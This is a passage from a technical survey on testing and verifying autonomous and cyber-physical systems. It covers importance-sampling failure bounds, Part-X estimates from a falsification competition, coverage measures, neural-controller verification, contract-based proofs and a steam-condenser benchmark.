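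Limited weights also allow a guaranteed bound. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(n − 1)(1 − α)]

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. If the 10,000 runs missed every right-hand failure, the bound at 95% confidence would be about 0.0087. This is correct but loose. Ten thousand ordinary random runs would find about 11 failures and give a bound of 0.0018.

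The last term also keeps the bound above 8.6/n at 95% confidence. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million therefore takes over 8.6 million runs, compared with three million runs without a failure under random sampling. The formula is more useful when failures are uncommon but not extremely rare.

In one experiment, Dietrich and colleagues calculated a set of safe starting states for a car with adaptive cruise control, assuming it could brake at 8 m/s². They then simulated a car that braked at only 3 m/s², and 0.845% of the starts led to a collision. The importance sampling bound approached this value faster than the random sampling bound. The gain was small for a quadrotor with a failure probability of about 1.37%. After a million simulations, the bound was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with random sampling.

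Testers can also check an importance sampling estimate by confirming that every counterexample from earlier searches has a reasonable probability under the sampler, and by comparing the estimate with the failure rate in a modest number of random runs. If the gust estimate of 0.0001 were right, 10,000 random runs would contain about one failure, and the chance of finding 11 would be negligible.

### Accelerated driving tests

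Researchers often use the term "accelerated evaluation" for applying these methods to self-driving cars. O'Kelly and co-authors applied importance sampling to complete driving systems in 2018, and Feng and co-authors used reinforcement learning in 2023 to make surrounding vehicles behave dangerously more often.

In Arief and colleagues' driving example, a car spends one minute following a human driver whose acceleration changes randomly every four seconds. Random sampling found no crashes at any of the settings they tried. They report that Deep-PrAE can assess whether the crash probability is below one in 100 million with 1,000 simulations, which take about 400 seconds, whereas random sampling would take 3.7 months.

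Recent work tries to cover several failure regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of sampling distributions. In its numerical examples, the method accurately estimates failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000, and its advantage over two existing methods grows as failures become rarer. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a surrogate model to choose scenarios and weights each result by how likely its scenario is in operation.

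Some evaluations still give a failure rate without statistical evidence that it reflects real-world outcomes, a practice that *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises.

Warner and colleagues' truck study applies directed sampling to commercial software. They model sensor error as a bell curve whose standard deviation grows with distance, reaching 2 m along the road for a vehicle 50 m ahead. They describe this as an upper limit on sensor error and argue that a truck whose sensor stays within it should be at least as safe as the model predicts. However, their likelihood calculation treats errors at successive moments as independent. A real sensor may misplace a vehicle in the same direction for several seconds, which would be extremely unlikely under their distribution even if each error were small. A sensor could therefore meet the limit at every moment and still cause more collisions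 than the model predicts.

### How Part-X divides the scenario space

Part-X, the method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, estimates what share of the scenario space fails. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, developed it for the case in which a search ends without a counterexample and the tester wants to know what follows. It works in stages:

1. Sample some scenarios across the whole space and fit a Gaussian process to their robustness.
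2. Add scenarios that Bayesian optimisation expects to have low robustness.
3. Calculate a cautious range for the robustness throughout the region. If the whole range is positive, classify the region as safe. If it is all negative, classify the region as failing.
4. Otherwise, cut the region in two and repeat the process in each half, with a separate Gaussian process.

Part-X keeps sampling regions it has already classified and can reverse a classification. It stops when it has classified every region, when the unclassified regions are too small to divide, or when the simulation budget runs out. It then uses its models to predict the failing share of the space, which Pedrielli and colleagues call the falsification volume. This share equals the failure probability only if every scenario in the space is equally likely.

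They tested Part-X on the F-16 ground-avoidance problem, varying the aircraft's starting height. At each height, they compared 50 runs of Part-X, each using up to 5,000 simulations, with 250,000 random simulations. At 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that 687 scenarios in a million fail, with an interval of 671 to 702. Random sampling gave 679, with a wider interval of 550 to 808. At 2,338.4 feet, four of the 50 Part-X runs found a failure, while random sampling found none.

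At 2,350 feet, neither method found a failure. For 250,000 random passes, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 12 in a million on the failure probability, whereas Part-X's upper limit was 0.048 in a million. The Part-X runs used no more simulations than that, so the 250-fold difference comes from the Gaussian processes' assumptions about untested scenarios.

### Part-X and random sampling in the 2026 competition

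The 2026 competition report gives Part-X's 95% intervals for the share of inputs that fail, but Khandait and colleagues do not analyse them in depth. Random sampling provides a check on them. For example, it found a violation of the second-gear requirement in all ten searches, after 74.1 simulations on average, which is ten failures in 741 runs, or about 1.3%. The table compares Part-X's intervals with those calculated in this way from random sampling, all under the fixed input rules.

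| Requirement | Failing share, from random sampling | Failing share, from Part-X |
|---|---|---|
| 120 mph limit | below 0.02% | 0 to 0.06% |
| Engine speed limit | 3% to 9% | 12% to 28% |
| First gear | 2% to 8% | 22% to 59% |
| Second gear | 0.6% to 2.3% | 0 to 0 |
| Fourth gear | 1.0% to 3.6% | 0 to 7.7% |
| 35 mph if engine speed stays low | 0.3% to 1.1% | 6% to 19% |
| Five cars: every gap stays above 7.5 | 0.03% to 0.16% | 0 to 0 |

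The intervals are compatible for the 120 mph limit and fourth gear. Part-X's intervals are much higher for three other requirements. If at least 22% of scenarios broke the first-gear requirement, random sampling would need fewer than five simulations on average to find a violation, but it needed 20.5. For the remaining two requirements, Part-X reports that no part of the space fails.

Different inputs might explain some of this. Both methods had to hold each gearbox pedal setting for at least five seconds and used the same pedal ranges, but Khandait and colleagues do not state how many settings the random sampler used. A sampler that held each setting for ten seconds would follow the same rules but search a different set of scenarios, and a different share of them might fail.

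Different inputs cannot explain the zeros, because Part-X found failures in its own searches. It found a violation of the second-gear requirement in all ten attempts, after 66.5 simulations on average, and the independent validator confirmed every one. It also found a violation of the five-car requirement in all ten attempts. A small change to a pedal usually shifts the time of a gear change only slightly, so most failing scenarios should have other failing scenarios around them, and the failing share must then be above zero.

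The way Part-X calculates its intervals may be responsible. In the F-16 experiment, the intervals reflect how much the estimates varied between repeated runs. If the competition's intervals do the same, "0 to 0" means that the models from all ten runs predicted no failing volume. Such an interval doesn't account for errors that all the runs share.

This mistake can occur even after testing has found a failure, because a Gaussian process may predict negative robustness only very close to the failing scenario. With ten pedal settings, a box that extends 10% of the range in each direction from that scenario fills only one ten-millionth of the space. Part-X estimates volumes by evaluating its models at random points, which could easily miss such a small box.

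Pedrielli and colleagues also prove limits on the volume that Part-X classifies wrongly, but the proofs rely on assumptions that are hard to check:

- Robustness must be smooth within each of a collection of regions. The gear requirements have flat robustness with sudden jumps, and the boundaries between the flat areas need not line up with Part-X's rectangular cuts.
- The settings of each Gaussian process, including how quickly robustness can vary, must be known. In practice, Part-X estimates at least some of them from the same few runs that it uses to classify the region. If it overestimates how far similarity extends, it can classify a region as safe although a narrow failure lies between the samples.
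- The first model must pass cross-validation, which means predicting runs left out of the fit. Twenty initial runs, the number in the competition, are unlikely to include a failure that affects 1% of scenarios.

Random runs can test the result without any of these assumptions. If 1.3% of scenarios break the second-gear requirement, 500 random runs have a 99.9% chance of including at least one failure, and a single failure would be enough to reject an upper limit of zero on the failure rate.

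## What can be said about scenarios that were not tested

A search that ends without a counterexample proves only that the scenarios it ran met the requirement. If the tester drew those scenarios at random, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but some failures may still exist. Testers often also measure coverage, meaning how thoroughly the tests explored a space. Coverage can reveal neglected regions, but a claim about untested scenarios also needs an assumption about how the system behaves between the tested ones.

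### A full score and a missed failure

Suppose a driver holds both pedals steady, so two pedal positions, each from 0% to 100% of the pedal's range, define a scenario. The tester divides each range into ten bands, which makes 100 cells, and runs one test at the centre of each cell. The table gives this test set's scores on five measures. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) introduced cell occupancy and discusses the other measures except the last.

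| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-cell count | Number of cells that contain a test | 100 of 100 |
| Cell occupancy | log(occupied cells) / log(all cells) | 1, the maximum |
| Dispersion | Greatest distance from any scenario to the nearest test | 7.1 percentage points |
| Star discrepancy | Take every box with one corner at zero on both pedals, and find the largest gap between its share of the tests and its share of the area | 0.0975 (0 would be perfectly even) |
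| Pairwise combinations | Share of all pairs of throttle band and brake band that occur in a test | 100% |

Now suppose the controller fails whenever the throttle is between 46% and 54%. The tests used throttle settings of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, so all 100 pass, although 8% of scenarios fail. A set of 100 random scenarios would miss this failure only about once in 4,000 attempts. The grid does worse because it has only ten throttle settings. With 100 evenly spaced settings, eight tests would have failed.

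In higher dimensions, the cell occupancy score can be much larger than the fraction of cells visited. The gearbox scenarios with ten pedal settings have 10 billion cells if each setting's range is divided into ten bands. A search that puts 1,500 runs in 1,500 different cells visits 0.000015% of them, but its cell occupancy is 0.32. Adimoolam and colleagues use logarithms to keep the score in a convenient range, so it is useful for comparing test sets but is not a percentage of the space.

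Pairwise coverage needs far fewer runs. For ten settings with ten bands each, 121 well-chosen tests can include every pair of bands from any two settings. However, in the earlier rough illustration of the 120 mph requirement, five settings had to fall in particular bands at once. Covering every combination of bands for any five settings takes at least 100,000 tests.

Other measures are based on the system's behaviour instead of its inputs. State coverage measures which speeds, positions and other internal values the tests reached. Adimoolam and colleagues point out that these values can be hard to obtain from a large industrial model, and that a search may waste time trying to reach states that the system can never enter. In *On Falsification of Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lidén Eddeland (2022) proposes modelling the physical system as a hybrid automaton and measuring which of its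 modes the tests exercised. This measure, called mode coverage, is meant to help engineers decide when to stop testing. For the gearbox, a single run could visit all four gears.

Requirement-based criteria score a set of runs on two of the earlier checks: whether each condition occurred, and whether each part of the formula determined the robustness in at least one run. But the 120 mph requirement has no condition and only one part, so any single run gets the full score.

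### What a passing run says about its neighbours

A passing run can certify nearby scenarios if the tester knows how quickly robustness can change. Suppose that for any two scenarios x and x′,

|ρ(x) − ρ(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where d is the largest difference in any one setting and L is a known rate. A run with robustness r then proves that every scenario closer than r/L also meets the requirement.

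For example, suppose that only the throttle varies and that the robustness of a speed limit changes by at most 2 mph for each percentage point of throttle. Tests at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% put every throttle setting within 5 points of a test, so robustness at any setting is at most 10 mph lower than at the nearest test. If every test passes by more than 10 mph, the whole range is safe. A test that passes by only 0.4 mph shows safety only within 0.2 points on either side.

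The same argument works with ten settings, but ten grid values for each setting require 10 billion runs. At one second each, these would take about 317 years on one computer. Halving the spacing would require 1,024 times as many. A tester can save runs by using a coarser grid where the margins are large, but a system that comes close to its limit in many places still needs a fine grid in those places.

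Without a known limit on how quickly robustness can change as the scenario changes, no finite number of passing tests can rule out a failure in an untested scenario. A second system could give exactly the same results on every test and still have a sharp dip in robustness between the tested scenarios.

Adimoolam and colleagues prove that a search that keeps entering new cells will eventually find a failure if robustness is continuous (it has no sudden jumps), a counterexample has other counterexamples all around it, and the cells are small enough. The theorem does not give the required cell size, so a tester who knows only that robustness is continuous cannot tell when to stop.

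Estimating the rate from the test results is risky, because the steepest slope between two tested scenarios is only a lower bound on the true rate. In the example with the faulty throttle band, the slopes between tests could all be gentle. Physics can help bound the rate, since an engine's maximum torque limits how fast a car can accelerate. But software can switch abruptly from one action to another, so bounding the rate for the whole system usually requires some knowledge of the controller. For the gear requirements, robustness jumps, so no finite rate exists.

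### Reachability on a learned model with an error bound

A learned surrogate can support a proof if its error has a proven bound. Suppose a surrogate of the gearbox predicts the speed to within 2 mph at every moment, for every permitted pedal signal. If reachability analysis shows that the predicted speed never comes within 3 mph of the speed limit, the real speed never comes within 1 mph of it.

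Such a limit on the error is difficult to prove. In 2021, Bak and colleagues measured the errors of their linear Koopman surrogates in simulations from the corners and centre of the set of starting states. For a steam governor, the average errors at the times they checked were between 0.0003 and 0.0007, but other starting states could give larger errors. They left error bounds as a possible topic for future research.

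Ding and Deka (2025) address this problem in *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty*. Their method learns Koopman eigenfunctions, which are quantities computed from the state that grow, shrink or rotate at a fixed rate along every run. They limit when a run could get from one set of states to another.

In an invented example, one such quantity starts between 8 and 10 and halves every second. It is between 1 and 2 in the unsafe region, so a run could be there only between 2 and 3.3 seconds after it starts. A second quantity starts between 1 and 1.1 and doubles every second. It is between 16 and 20 in the unsafe region, so a run could be there only between 3.9 and 4.3 seconds after it starts. The two intervals do not overlap, so no run reaches the unsafe region.

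With learned eigenfunctions, the ends of these intervals are uncertain. Ding and Deka prove that, with a chosen probability, the error stays below a calculated limit. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The tester knows how quickly each learned eigenfunction can change from one state to another. In their experiments, Ding and Deka estimated this rate from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor, so the problem described above returns in a smaller form.
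- The error of each learned eigenfunction has a known bound.
- The rates of growth and rotation are correct. Including their uncertainty is future work.
- Nothing outside the system varies during the run. The method therefore does not cover a driver who moves the pedals.

The number of points at which the method must evaluate the learned functions also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For sets of volume 1, a rate of 1, a tolerance of 0.02 and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 21,000 points for two variables, 1.7 million for three and 3 × 10²⁰ for ten. (This assumes one eigenfunction per variable. The points are evaluations of a learned function, which are much cheaper than simulations.)

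The experiments used two systems with two variables and one with three. On both two-variable systems, all 1,000 trials at each setting stayed within the calculated error limit. On the three-variable system, the Rössler attractor, Ding and Deka found that no run could reach a target region within one second. A method that computed reachable sets with 73 observables was inconclusive because its overestimate of the reachable states overlapped the target.

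### Verifying a small neural controller

A tester who knows the equations of motion and the network's weights does not need to learn a surrogate. For a set of starting states, a verifier can calculate which actions the network could output and which states those actions lead to, then repeat this for each control step. The result covers every starting state in the set.

A network with two neurons shows why this is hard. A car is e metres from the centre of its lane, and e can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The controller's output is

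u = max(0, −e) − max(0, e)

and the next position is e + 0.5u. In fact, u always equals −e, so the car halves its distance from the centre at every step.

Simple interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent of each other and of e. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1, and the next position appears to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated range extends almost 58 metres to either side, so the verifier can't prove that the car stays in its lane.

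Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If e is positive, the first neuron outputs zero and the second outputs e, so the next position is exactly 0.5e. The negative case is similar. But each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so 50 neurons can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, and the number can multiply again at the next control step. Practical verifiers rule out impossible cases and use tighter approximations than plain intervals, but there is still a tradeoff between tight bounds and few cases.

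The physical model also makes verification harder. *ARCH-COMP25 Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, 2025) describes the seven problems in the verification competition mentioned earlier. All had known nonlinear equations, and three included switching between modes. With a neural controller, the verifier must handle the network's cases as well, so the realistic targets are networks with few inputs. For a controller that uses camera images, the verifier would also need equations for how the image changes as the car moves.

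### Checking parts under contracts

Another approach is to prove what can be proved about each component and test the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this with contracts. A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee, and a run satisfies it if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does.

ScenicProver's first case study is a simplified emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within a metre, the median is too, however wrong the camera is. Establishing this requires no simulation, and the conditions for both guarantees hold in 35% of the scenarios. ScenicProver can therefore run all its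 tests on the other 65%.

The tool then combines the results. If the brakes meet their contract in at least 99% of runs and the sensors meet theirs in at least 98%, both do so in at least 97%, even if their failures are related. The tool also multiplies the confidence levels, which requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, so the two results cannot come from the same set of simulations.

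Vin and colleagues compared this approach with an analysis that did not use the sensor guarantees. The table gives, after eight hours of testing, the proven lower bound on the share of scenarios that meet the requirement.

| System | Scenarios that need no testing | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
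| Drone flying along a wall in wind | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The saved simulations roughly account for the drone improvement. Skipping 53% of scenarios lets the same amount of simulation cover 2.1 times as many, and the upper bound on the failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19%. The savings account less well for the braking result. Skipping 35% lets the same amount of simulation cover only 1.5 times as many scenarios, yet 15 minutes with the guarantees gave a better bound than eight hours without them. The assumed guarantees may have excluded sensor errors that the analysis without them counted as failures. If so, much of the improvement depends on those guarantees being true.

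The braking figure also depends on the assumption that full braking slows the car as expected in at least 99% of cases, so more sensor testing could not raise the overall bound above 99%.

The proofs are becoming quicker to write. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and uses the proof checker Lean to verify each proof. This prevents a faulty proof from passing, but a contract can still omit an important condition.

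### Reusing tests on different roads

In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) divide the journey into parts instead of the system. They run the controller separately on a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout, then combine the results to estimate how often it would meet a requirement on routes made from these pieces.

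For example, suppose a car is required to come close to stopping at most once. On the straight road, it makes no near-stop in 90% of runs and one in the other 10%. At the intersection, it makes none in 60%, one in 35% and more than one in 5%. On a route with the straight road followed by the intersection, the chance of meeting the requirement is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 91.5%. The calculation includes the near-stops already made because they determine how many more are allowed.

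The car may reach the intersection at a higher speed than in the separate intersection tests. The method therefore uses importance sampling to give more weight to tests whose starting states resemble those at the end of the straight road. This works only if the two sets of states overlap and the controller's actions depend only on the current state, not on earlier observations.

Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller on seven routes with four requirements, and compared their combined estimates with estimates from 1,000 direct simulations of each route. Across the 28 pairs of route and requirement, the average difference was about 4 percentage points. The largest was 11.6 points, where the direct estimate was 31.0% and the combined one 42.6%. For the two safety requirements, the combined estimate was higher in 9 of 14 cases, which made the controller look safer than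 it did in direct simulation. These errors are too large for requirements that a system must meet 99.9% of the time.

Reusing tests still saves a lot of work. With 15 minutes for each piece of road, the method produced an average of 14.6 times as many runs as 15 minutes of direct simulation. Its estimates deviated from their long-run values by an average of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for direct simulation. However, Pomalapally and colleagues measured each method against its own long-run value, so this comparison leaves out any lasting error from combining the pieces. When both methods had 15 minutes in total, their average deviations were nearly the same, at 3.8 and 3.9 points.

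### The steam condenser

An example from the falsification competition shows how misleading a failed search can be. A recurrent neural network, which keeps some memory of earlier inputs, controls a steam condenser, which turns steam back into water. The tester varies the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds into the run.

FReaK found a failure in each of its ten 2025 searches with free input shapes, but no tool in the 2026 results of Khandait and colleagues found one. Part-X estimates the share of the scenario space that fails. Its upper bound on that share was zero for free shapes and 27 in a million for the fixed shape of 20 equal steps.

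Every search had the same requirement and the same permitted range of steam flow, but the shape of the signal varied.

| Search | Shape of the steam-flow signal | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| FalCAuN | 3.99, 4.00 or 4.01 every second, joined by straight lines | none |
| ForeSee | constant steps | none |
| Part-X and ConBO-LS | smooth curve through evenly spaced points | none |
| LLM-Falsifier, up to 100 simulations | smooth curve through evenly spaced points | none |
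| FReaK | its own choice | in all ten searches |

There are therefore two possible explanations. FReaK's failing signals may lie outside the spaces the other tools searched, for example because they change too abruptly for a smooth curve to follow. Or the other tools may have been able to generate similar signals but failed to find them. To distinguish the two, a tester could convert one of FReaK's signals as closely as possible to the signal shape each other tool uses, then run it again. If the converted signal still causes a failure, the tool that uses that shape missed a failure in its own search space.

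Even if Part-X's result is almost right, it does not show that failures are hard to find. Suppose a failure requires each of 20 settings to be in a particular tenth of its range. Such failures occupy 10⁻²⁰ of the space, which is practically zero, but a search with information about which way to change each setting could still find one quickly.

Earlier work suggests that the requirement is hard to violate. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) describes the condenser model, which has five continuous state variables and a network with six internal states. Three local searches, starting from constant steam flows of 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01, reduced the robustness from about 0.2 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004, but not below zero, so none found a violation. These results alone don't show whether a violation is impossible or the searches narrowly missed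 one.

When several tools find no failures, the evidence is also weaker than it seems, because searches that use the same smooth curves will all miss a failure that needs a sudden change. ATheNA also found no failures with a hand-written score that favoured large swings in steam flow from 29.5 seconds onwards, a sensible guess for a requirement that starts at 30 seconds.

The condenser is a reasonable candidate for direct verification because its equations are known and its network is small. A proof covering every permitted signal would settle whether the tools had missed anything, but FReaK's results show that no such proof can exist for freely shaped inputs.

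### Outside the scenarios and the simulator

Even a complete proof covers only the scenarios that the tester described. The gearbox model always starts with the car at rest, so no analysis of its scenarios can reveal a fault that occurs only if the controller restarts while the car is moving. Coverage measures have the same limit because they compare the tests only with the described scenarios, so they cannot reveal that others are missing. Incident reports and engineers' experience are better for finding missing scenarios.

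Errors in the simulator affect every method in this section. Vin and colleagues state that their test results hold for the simulated system and leave the differences between simulation and reality to future work. Small errors can matter, because the speed at full throttle only just exceeds the 120 mph limit. A simulator that calculated speeds 0.2% too low would show no violation, and running more simulations would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

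Conditions also change after deployment. Brakes wear, developers retrain neural networks, and a car may move to a place with more rain. In the emergency braking study, more rain would lower the share of scenarios in which the sensor guarantees apply below 35%, so the 94.59% bound would have to be recalculated. Contracts make such changes easier to handle because they list the assumptions and show which components need testing again. The car can also check some assumptions as it drives. For instance, it can use a rain sensor to detect when the laser's guarantee no longer applies. These checks cover only the conditions that someone thought to include.
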